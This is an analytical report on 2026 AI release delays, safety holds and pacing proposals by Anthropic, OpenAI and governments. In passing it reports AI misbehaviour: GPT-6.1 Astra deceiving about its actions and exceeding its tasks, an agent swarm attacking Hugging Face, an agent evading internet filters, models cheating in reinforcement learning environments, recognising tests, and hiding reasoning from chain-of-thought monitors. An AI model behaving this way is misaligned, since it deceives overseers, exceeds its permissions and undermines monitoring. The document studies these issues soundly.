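The argument is strong for GPT-5.6 but harder to extend to later models. The administration finalized its framework in August but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner's Lawfare article lists basic questions that remained open in October, including which models the framework covers. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable but objects that the government had been doing so without published criteria or deadlines. A company that doesn't know how long a review will last has to leave extra time in its schedule or risk missing its release date.

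OpenAI also launched GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations first, on September 3, but planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The restricted stage was therefore probably shorter than GPT-5.6's. The total wait could still have been longer, because any government review before the launch would not have been public.

Later in September, six companies signed a White House accord that commits them to audits, risk reviews and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and reports that the president called the approach "self-policing". The accord seems less likely than the June order to delay a launch, unless companies choose to wait for the auditors.

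### Waiting times in European and state law

As Stelling and colleagues describe them, the main laws that refer to safety frameworks do not set a fixed waiting time before release. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they meet their obligations under the European Union's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks.

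The closest thing to a standard period for outside testing before release is 20 business days, or about four weeks, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* discusses. The paper warns that the model may change a lot during this time, so that evaluators end up testing something different from what customers receive. This weakens the testing, but it also means that the testing can overlap with the developer's final work on the model. A four-week test delays release by four weeks only if the model is otherwise finished when the test begins.

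California's law could make a company's self-imposed waiting period legally enforceable, because the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. But it is unclear what counts as a violation, and the maximum fine is less than Anthropic pays xAI for an hour of computing capacity. The law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

### Effect on the interval between releases

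The GPT-5.6 delay shows how a wait can postpone one release without slowing the ones that follow. GPT-5.6 reached general release on July 9, and GPT-6 Astra launched 56 days later, on September 3. If GPT-5.6 had not been restricted and Astra had launched on the same date, the interval would have been 69 days. The 13-day wait lengthened the interval before GPT-5.6 and shortened the next one by the same amount.

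As in the earlier example of longer tests, a constant wait lengthens only the interval in which it is introduced. Later intervals are longer than normal only if the wait is still growing. Suppose a company has a new model ready every 60 days, and the government doesn't review the first, reviews the second for 14 days and reviews every later one for 30. The intervals between releases would be 74 days, then 76, then 60 from then on.

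Review could lengthen intervals permanently if the reviewers ran out of capacity. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic release a new flagship about every 19 days, so a single government team that spent the full 30 days on each would fall further and further behind. Two teams could keep up with these two companies, but they would have little time left for Google, xAI or Meta. The real burden is probably lighter, because some flagships may not count as covered models and reviews can be shorter than 30 days.

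Outside evaluators face a similar limit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that evaluators could stay at a company continuously instead of setting up a new arrangement for each system change. They could then study a model while the company was still training it. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in the middle of METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. The study was not a release test, but it shows that outsiders can work inside a company without stopping launches.

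Neither the June order nor the limits on GPT-5.6 prevented a company from training its next model. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came closer to doing so, because the Commerce Department's letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. If staff were using those models to build their successors, cutting off some employees for weeks could have slowed the next generation. No such delay is apparent, as Anthropic kept releasing new Opus models about two months apart. But those models were probably well advanced by June, so any lost research time would show up only in later ones.

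## Deliberate safety delays and proposals to limit the pace

AI companies have also held models back without a government order, and campaigners have long urged them to do so more often. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

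No leading company agreed to pause. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 and released it to customers in February 2024. Training took about 100 days, so Google must have started the run before the proposed six-month pause would have ended. The run used more than twice as much compute as GPT-4's. Amodei wrote in 2026 that a pause "made little sense back then" because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

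In September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe, but it dropped this commitment in February 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In a 2026 report summarized by Fudan University, Anthropic argued that a company pausing alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. It favored a pause only if frontier companies in several countries stopped together and could verify that the others had stopped. OpenAI also wanted coordination, and Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organization to help with it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*.

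### Claude Mythos, February to June 2026

In the same month that it dropped the promise, Anthropic began its four-month hold on Mythos, which it had already trained. It said the model was too dangerous for the public, mainly because of its hacking abilities. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic let chosen partners use a preview from April, though an unauthorized group also got access on the day of the announcement. General release came in June with Fable 5, which has the same pretraining loss as the preview and safeguards against hacking requests.

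A shortage of computing capacity could also explain the wait, and a company might prefer calling a model too dangerous to sell to admitting that it lacks the chips. Mythos and Fable are among Anthropic's largest models, so serving them to millions of customers takes a lot of recent hardware. Anthropic got all of xAI's first Colossus datacenter in May and part of Colossus 2 in June, just as Fable 5 went on general sale.

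But a company that is only short of chips can ration a model with high prices or usage limits, without vetting its customers. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic's later releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are variants of the same underlying model, but only vetted organizations can use Mythos. The two probably cost about the same to run, so a chip shortage can't explain why Anthropic restricts only one of them. Concern about misuse therefore probably determined who got Mythos in April, while capacity may have affected how long everyone else waited. Without figures for Anthropic's spare capacity that spring, outsiders can't tell how much of the four-month wait was due to each cause.

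The hold lengthened one model's cycle time, but there is no sign that it slowed the next one. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 by about two months. If Anthropic had released the model in February and Fable 5.1 had still come out in August, the interval would have been about six months. Anthropic also released Opus 4.8 in May, so customers kept getting new models during the hold. A hold on sales also doesn't stop a company's researchers from using a model to build its successor.

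### The September essay and OpenAI's canceled model

In his first essay on pacing, published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind since 2023. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an AI platform that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

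The essay proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research, but he committed Anthropic only to the first step, which does not delay anything by itself.

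Ten days later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, Anthropic explained in the launch announcement that its call for pacing was mostly about models that could fully automate AI research. It expected companies to be able to train such models soon and did not think existing safety measures would be enough for them. This is consistent with the essay, which did not call for a halt to training, but it also means the essay placed no limit on the models Anthropic was selling at the time.

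That same month, on September 28, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and tended to go beyond its assigned tasks without asking. OpenAI kept the base model for further reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The company therefore did not have to repeat pretraining.

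Asianet Newsable also reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after an agent got around internet filters and contacted a public chatbot. A pause in pretraining could directly delay the next base model. But in November OpenAI had an unreleased base model with a clearly lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra's, so the pause was probably short or did not cover that model.

### Anthropic's announcement of November 30

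Amodei went further in a second essay, published eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, announcing that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if its safeguards weren't good enough by January.

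Anthropic is using the time partly to protect its model weights from theft. It has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, and says it has fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. It is also improving its training data and reinforcement learning tasks so that models behave as intended, and checking whether major new algorithms would make models harder to monitor. Mathur reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to this work, mainly from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams, and that more than 100 others were moving to it.

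Amodei announced three other delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, and had put off full internal use of one advanced model. The company would also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. The table compares these with the delays earlier in the year.

| Delay | Stated reason | What it held up | Effect on intervals |
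|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, Feb–Jun | Dangerous capabilities | General release | Longer before Fable 5, shorter after it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, canceled in Sep | Deception, exceeding its instructions | One release | One long interval instead of two short ones |
| Anthropic's next base model, Nov to Jan | Security and alignment | Pretraining | One interval between base models longer by six weeks or more |
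| Anthropic's new frontier models | Detection of misuse | General release | Longer before the models it holds, and possibly shorter after them |
| One advanced Anthropic model | More testing and monitoring | Full internal use | Possibly slower work on its successor |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Limiting AI's role in building AI | Use in capabilities research | A small delay to every generation |

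Only the 14-day wait recurs by design. How much research time it loses depends on how much the new model would speed up research, because staff can keep using the old one. If the new model would make research 20% faster, working at the old speed for 14 days loses a little over two days of progress. If it would double the speed, the loss is a week. The full two weeks would be lost only if research could not continue without the new model.

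The pretraining delay could also recur if Anthropic raises its requirements again for each generation and can't meet them while the previous model trains.

The pause on general release seems to affect models that are already better than anything Anthropic sells. The best internal model, from November, is almost seven AECI points ahead of Fable 5.2, a lead of about three months at Anthropic's recent rate of progress. Some of these models might have stayed internal anyway because of their cost or unfinished testing.

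A long hold would be expensive for Anthropic. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and Fable 5.2 will be six months old in May 2027. Amodei called the setbacks to internal and commercial launches "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. However, much of the cost of the current hold would come only if it lasts into the spring.

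### Doubts about the delays

In a share prospectus published on October 26, Anthropic told investors that it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights from theft, according to Tech Trenches. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the original November start date, but the company disclosed the delay before that date, so it did not invent the delay afterward to explain a missed start.

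The prospectus doesn't establish that safety was the only reason for the delay. A company may gain little by starting a training run just before much better hardware arrives. Nvidia's Rubin racks were reaching customers in growing numbers in late 2026, and Colossus 2 was due to keep expanding until February. There is no evidence that hardware influenced Anthropic's decision, but outsiders couldn't distinguish a delay for hardware from a delay for safety.

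Critics also point out that Anthropic kept selling new models, as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 both came out between the two essays. This is a fair objection to the claim that Anthropic slowed its launches in the autumn, but it is not evidence against the pretraining delay, because Anthropic had pretrained both models well before November. If the postponed run takes three or four months and post-training and testing take a few more, customers would notice the delay only around mid-2027.

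Anthropic wrote in a draft of its prospectus that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, because new models bring in customers and revenue, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

The published prospectus also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious rivals. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as committing Anthropic only to admitting evaluators, with any further pacing dependent on the whole industry. On this reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Anthropic went slightly beyond this position on pacing when it imposed the six-week delay and 14-day wait on itself alone, but both are too short to show that it would accept a delay that threatened the plan.

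The 14-day rule is particularly hard to check. It exempts safety, security and alignment work, which is often hard to distinguish from capabilities research. Tech Trenches notes that the second essay describes no public log of what the new model does during the two weeks. Embedded evaluators could check, but thezvi writes that companies, partly to protect trade secrets, have not given them the full employee-like access they promised.

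Anthropic's share price rose about 7% on the morning of the second essay. The rise is weak evidence that investors thought the delay would cost the company little or bring good publicity, because index funds also had to buy the stock that day, according to Tech Trenches.

### How much six weeks matters

Amodei argues that six weeks is substantial because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, the delay would use up almost half of that lead. He puts the gap between US and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months, so the same delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of it. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that freely downloadable models, many of them Chinese, trail closed ones by only about four months.

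The true loss is probably less than six weeks. In a footnote to the essay, Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If better methods cut the compute needed for a given model roughly threefold each year, in line with the earlier estimates of algorithmic progress, six weeks of research reduces it by about 12%. A four-month run would then finish about two weeks sooner, recovering a third of the delay. Anthropic may recover less because it has moved some researchers to other work.

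At the recent rate of about 29 AECI points a year, six weeks of progress is about 3.3 points, somewhat less than Anthropic gained from each of its last two Fable updates. So the delay matters in a close race but would be hard to see in a chart of capability over several years. It is much shorter than the Mythos hold, but it may affect later models more because it postpones a new base model.

### A legal waiting period

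In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of AI self-improvement, and pacing. He wants all frontier companies to face similar limits, which would remove much of the disadvantage to a company that delays alone. He considers a full stop to AI development impossible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

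Companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, not only before selling it. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and regulators could block training as well as release. The power to block training, unlike the US government's informal review of releases, could directly lengthen the interval between base models.

The speed limit would legally require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research, compared with Anthropic's 14-day wait. The proposed wait is this long because AI cannot yet build its own successor but may soon be able to. It would delay each generation by 10 to 15 days if the new model would make research 20% faster, and by 30 to 45 days if it would double the speed. Since Anthropic's last three unreleased models were only one to two months apart, a company could often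 finish another model before it was allowed to use the previous one for research. Its research would then always rely on AI that was at least two or three months old.

Tech Trenches objects that a large public company can pay for an evaluator and withstand a long wait much more easily than a smaller one trying to reach the frontier. Anthropic had also recently promoted a much weaker bill in Congress. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a federal judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Amodei's second essay went further but named no bill or sponsor for the speed limit.

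### Limits based on pretraining loss

Pachocki proposed in November that AI companies agree on a level of capability that none would exceed until researchers reached a specific safety milestone. The limit would depend on log-perplexity and other measurements. One possible milestone is a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behavior. Once researchers reached the milestone, companies would agree on the next limit and milestone.

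Pachocki did not give a number for the first limit, but he expects major new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732. If log-perplexity kept falling at its 2026 rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 around early February 2027 and 0.68 about seven weeks later, so a limit in that range would have to take effect quickly. This straight-line forecast is doubtful, however, if one new base model caused most of the recent drop.

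A loss limit would delay new base models but might not delay named releases. Once a company reached the limit, its next base model would have to wait for a breakthrough in monitoring, which could take months or years. The company could still post-train its existing base model and sell the results, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so customers might keep getting new models every two months.

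Kaplan replied on December 4 that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable.

Companies could also manipulate the measure. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker. This would cost almost nothing and let the company avoid the limit. Pachocki acknowledges that loss is difficult to compare between companies, and this would make the manipulation harder to detect.

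Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. A model that can earn a reward by cheating may learn to cheat in other situations.

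Larger base models might behave better. On Anthropic's automated measure of misaligned behavior, where lower is better, scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, according to IT之家. But Kaplan warns that models increasingly recognize when people are testing them, so the larger models might instead score better because they are better at noticing the test.

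Kaplan accepts part of Pachocki's reasoning about monitoring. A stronger base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at following instructions to control what it wrote in its reasoning. Kaplan thinks more capable monitoring models could still catch specific kinds of misconduct, such as tampering with a test.

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than it first appears, since both want other measurements alongside loss. Pachocki had already listed the failure to measure post-training as a weakness. Kaplan would add measurements of the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up research. Kaplan also wants outside auditors and a wait before a new model helps build its successor. A limit on the finished model's capability would make it harder to get around the rule with post-training,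 so it could affect named releases as well as base models. Zvi quotes Altman as hoping that the companies can agree on common limits, but neither Pachocki nor Kaplan has proposed a specific one.

### A formal model of pacing

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could limit both the danger from AI and the delay to its development by making two promises. A risk ceiling caps the chance of irreversibly losing control of AI in any month. A development deadline ensures that no stage of progress arrives more than a fixed number of months late, so that a rival doesn't overtake. The regulator has to set both without knowing how much protection a month of safety research will provide.

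In the model, one AI company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Its total compute doubles every six months. The speed of progress is

speed = φ(F) × √(compute used for capability research)

Here F is the capability of the company's best model and φ(F) is how productive research is with that model's help. In the main scenario, φ rises tenfold between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task. Because of the square root, four times as much research compute only doubles the speed.

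Safety research produces knowledge that also protects later models. It reduces both the risk that accumulates each month a powerful model is in use and the risk of moving to a stronger model that nobody yet understands. Delay prolongs the first risk and does not by itself reduce the second, so it helps only if the company uses the time to learn enough about safety to offset the added risk.

The scenario takes its figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The deadline allows 12 more months, for a total of 30. Without better safeguards, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. With all of the company's compute, each halving takes roughly 2.9 months, so all of them take 17.2 months, or 57% of the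 time available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the deadline and the danger ceiling.

That is a minimum, because the company also needs compute to develop its models. Gan shows that a strategy called learn-then-replay lets the company keep both promises as long as safety research is at least about 21% more productive than this minimum, which is about 69% of the productivity that the scenario assumes. The company first puts all its compute into safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Since compute quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its compute to match the research it would have done with half its compute a year earlier, and it can use the rest for safety.

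At that level of productivity, Gan's version of the strategy reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all of the value from the first two years, because the company devotes every spare chip to safety. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, another version needs a pause of only 7.5 months and reduces the five-year value by 4.1%.

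Learn-then-replay delays every stage of progress by the same number of months, so the interval between stages does not change. It is an extreme version of Anthropic's six-week delay. By the scenario's figures, six weeks with all compute devoted to safety would cut the danger by a little over a quarter, but Anthropic has moved a much smaller share of its resources. The 100 or more additional staff are about 2% of its workforce of roughly 5,300, and 6% of its AI research compute went to safety in a sample week in July.

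The AI Futures Project has also suggested that companies do capability research only with models at least nine months old. This is the same kind of rule as Anthropic's 14-day wait, but the delay is about 20 times as long. It is also three to five times as long as the wait Amodei wants Congress to require.

Gan also finds that rules dividing up a company's compute fix the dates of progress but leave the risk uncertain, while a risk ceiling fixes the risk but leaves the dates uncertain. Pachocki's proposal would also make dates uncertain, because a company would have to wait for a milestone that nobody can schedule. A fixed 60- or 90-day wait is easier to plan around, but its safety benefit is harder to predict.

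The numbers from Gan's model are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75% risk is an assumption from the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. A risk ceiling also requires outside assessors to estimate the monthly chance of an event that has never happened. Gan does not model the rival's decisions and assumes that a 12-month delay is short enough.

Another weakness is that the model assumes compute keeps doubling even when the company earns nothing. Anthropic had $70.7 billion in purchase commitments and leases due within a year, according to Observer. A company that stopped serving customers for two years would struggle to pay for the compute growth that learn-then-replay depends on, unless governments or investors covered the cost.

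### Responses from rivals and governments

The newsletter writer Alberto wrote that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support for the September essay, and that Altman promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Sol and Luna ten days after the essay and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other frontier companies to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that they gave no threshold, timeline or means of enforcement. As it stands, the statement gives OpenAI no reason to change the date of any particular model.

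President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". His administration later got AI companies to sign the voluntary accord on audits and outside evaluations, but the accord does not limit the rate of progress. Alberto reports that China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. China had some grounds for suspicion, since the plan combined cooperation on safety with continued limits on chip exports.

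The two governments have since taken a smaller step. In his second essay, Amodei welcomed a hotline that the White House had arranged with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help each side learn about accidents, but it doesn't require either to delay a model. Fear of losing ground to China therefore remains a reason for US companies to keep voluntary delays short.

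## Launches that slipped or were hurried for other reasons

Apart from safety concerns, launches have slipped because training runs went badly or new chips didn't work, and companies have launched early because of pressure from rivals. Each case is a rough natural experiment, because something changed at a roughly known time and outsiders can see what happened to the release. The table lists six cases, with each slip measured from the expected date to the launch of the model or its replacement.

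| Model | Expected | What happened | Slip | Main reported cause | Who gave the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, first planned as GPT-5 | Mid-2024 | Released 27 Feb 2025 | About 8 months | A difficult, disappointing training run | OpenAI's engineers and press reports |
| Claude 3.5 Opus | End of 2024 | Replaced by Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | About 5 months | Disputed | Press reports and outside analysts |
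| Llama 4 Behemoth | Apr 2025 | Postponed to "fall or later" | At least 5 months, as planned in May 2025 | Too little improvement | Press reports |
| DeepSeek R2 | May 2025 | Still unreleased in mid-August 2025 | At least 2.5 months | Failed training on Huawei chips | One unnamed person |
| GPT-5.2 | Late Dec 2025 | Released 11 Dec 2025 | Up to 20 days early | Competition | Unnamed people, disputed by OpenAI |
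| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Jun 2026 | Replaced by Gemini 4 Argon, mid-Oct 2026 | About 3.5 months | A focus on smaller models, poor morale | DeepMind's head and press reports |

Disappointing training runs caused the longest delays. GPT-4.5 was about eight months late, and Meta postponed Behemoth by at least five months. Anthropic's four-month hold on Claude Mythos came close to these delays, but the US government's limits on GPT-5.6 delayed it by only 13 days. Competition brought GPT-5.2 forward by less than three weeks.

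### Training runs that disappointed

GPT-5 was first expected around mid-2024, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model*. By December development was behind schedule, and in February 2025 Altman said that OpenAI would release the model as GPT-4.5. OpenAI released a different model as GPT-5 in August, more than a year after the first expected date. The delay to the original model is therefore better measured as the eight months from mid-2024 to February 2025.

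Understanding AI cites press reports from late 2024 that the model, then codenamed Orion, was better than its predecessors, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI's engineers later said that the run needed more compute than any one of the company's clusters could supply, so they had to spread it over several, which their GPT-4 software could not handle. Some faults appeared only once in a hundred or a thousand training steps. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* mentions a rare bug in a routine for adding up numbers, which took a lot of work to find. Early on, the run was so slow that the estimated time to completion was around two years. The estimate came down as the team fixed problems during training.

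The engineers also said that compute no longer limited the best models they could produce, and that good training data was becoming the main constraint. This is compatible with the shortage of compute in any one cluster, because a company can have enough chips in total without having enough in one place. A bigger site would have spared OpenAI some of the work of linking clusters, but it would not have supplied more data. So datacenter construction may have contributed to a delay that looks from outside like a research failure.

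The trouble with GPT-4.5 probably lengthened the interval between OpenAI's base models as well as its own cycle time. At $150 per million output tokens, GPT-4.5 cost ten times as much as GPT-4o. OpenAI's loss record did not return to the same level until GPT-5.5, 14 months later. Some of the effort carried over to later work, since the improved systems would have let a much smaller team retrain GPT-4. OpenAI also released o1-preview and o1 to customers during the eight-month slip.

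Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus slipped at about the same time. Anthropic had promised it for late 2024, but Understanding AI reported that the company then removed that date from its website. In May 2025 a spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that Opus was coming soon, and Claude Opus 4 came out that month. Press reports had described the original model as behind schedule. But if SemiAnalysis was right that Anthropic kept it in-house to improve a smaller model, the missing launch was a business decision rather than a training failure.

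Meta delayed Behemoth because its engineers struggled to improve the model substantially, according to *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025). The launch moved from April to June and then to the fall or later. Meta had never publicly committed to a date, so the length of the delay is measured against internal plans that reached the press. Meta still released smaller Llama models in April, and OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing other models when they had trouble with their largest ones.

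### DeepSeek's failed switch to Huawei chips

DeepSeek's delay in 2025 is the clearest case of hardware holding up a model, because the company tried to switch chips between two models. *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025) cites three people familiar with the matter who said that Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's after it released its reasoning model R1 in January. DeepSeek tried to train R2 on the Ascend chips but ran into persistent technical problems. It could not complete a successful training run even with Huawei engineers on site, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference (running the finished model).

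This division of work makes sense because training is a harder test of a new chip. Thousands of chips may have to exchange results at every step for weeks, so a single failure can stop the whole run. During inference, separate groups of chips serve different users, so a failure in one group interrupts only some of the answers.

By mid-August the model was at least two and a half months late. The chip problems are better sourced than the claim that they caused the delay. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips* quotes the passage, in which only one person with knowledge of the situation calls the chip problems the main reason for the delay.

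If that person was right, DeepSeek lost time because it switched from chips that worked to ones its engineers could not get to work. The case therefore does not show that companies wait for new chips. The leading US companies were under no pressure to switch and could keep training on hardware they knew. DeepSeek could be delayed again if the authorities pushed it to retry the switch with each new model, though its engineers would probably learn something from each attempt.

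DeepSeek still released other models in the meantime. *AI Roundup 147* lists V3.2-Exp in September 2025 and two more V3.2 models around the start of December. DeepSeek called the December models "reasoning-first", so they may have taken over part of R2's role. The gaps between DeepSeek's releases were therefore shorter than the wait for R2.

### OpenAI's "code red" and GPT-5.2

On December 1, 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, such as advertising and AI agents. GPT-5.2 came out ten days later.

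Sun (2025) cites a report in The Verge that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December and moved the date to December 9. The model launched on December 11, which was at most 20 days early if the report is right. Some employees reportedly asked for a later release so they could improve the model further, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*.

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, said the code red memo helped with the release of GPT-5.2 but was not the reason it came that week (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Test customers had already had the model for several weeks, so OpenAI had a working version before the memo. This fits both accounts, because OpenAI could not have built GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3 in so short a time, but it could have skipped some final improvements to launch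 sooner.

Simo also said that OpenAI had been building the model for "many months". It launched only 28 days after GPT-5.1, so work on the two models must have overlapped, and competition could have affected only the last stage. If OpenAI had waited until December 31, the interval after GPT-5.1 would have been 48 days, and the next interval would have been 20 days shorter, assuming the following release kept its date.

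GPT-5.2 also changed the underlying base model only modestly. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the company had made improvements in pretraining, but its loss record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The case is therefore evidence about named releases, but provides little evidence about whether competition can hurry a much better base model.

Pressure from a rival can move the launch of a nearly finished model by days or weeks, but Google's earlier experience suggests that a company with no such model needs far longer to respond. Google declared a code red after OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* (Albergotti, 2025) describes the race that followed, in which Google built the first Gemini. Google announced that model in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared.

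Moving people and chips to one product can also delay others. *AI Roundup 147* reports that OpenAI held daily calls and temporarily transferred staff, while it postponed advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse. That month Google, whose Gemini 3 was ahead on important benchmarks, released Gemini 3 Deep Think to its top-tier subscribers only after delays for safety evaluations. This is consistent with companies taking more time when they are ahead, though a single example is weak support.

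### Google's canceled Gemini 3.5 Pro

In May 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company's next major model would come out in June. Most observers expected Gemini 3.5 Pro, but it never appeared (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026). A spokesperson later confirmed that Google had dropped it (Khaleej Times, *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*, 2026). Google gave its replacement, Gemini 4 Argon, to selected cybersecurity partners on September 30. General release followed in mid-October (CNA, *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*).

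Accounts of the cause differ. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over Google's DeepMind lab after its co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped aside in August. He said Google had taken a small step back to concentrate on its faster but less powerful Flash models, according to TuttoAndroid's *Gemini 4 è ormai pronto* (2026). But TuttoAndroid also reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro had been stuck in tests with partners since June, which suggests Google had a model and was not satisfied with it. Mills cites earlier reporting that poor morale at DeepMind was part of the reason, and several leaders of the Gemini project left the company. None of these accounts gives a chip shortage as a cause. Argon is larger than Google's earlier Pro models, so Google changed both its managers and the kind of flagship it was building.

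Google seems to have developed the replacement very quickly. TuttoAndroid reports that Gemini 4's pretraining started on July 21 and that the model had reached post-training about two months later. If so, Argon went from the start of pretraining to general release in about 12 weeks, less time than many frontier models spend in pretraining alone. The report is secondhand, and July 21 might not be when the run that produced Argon started.

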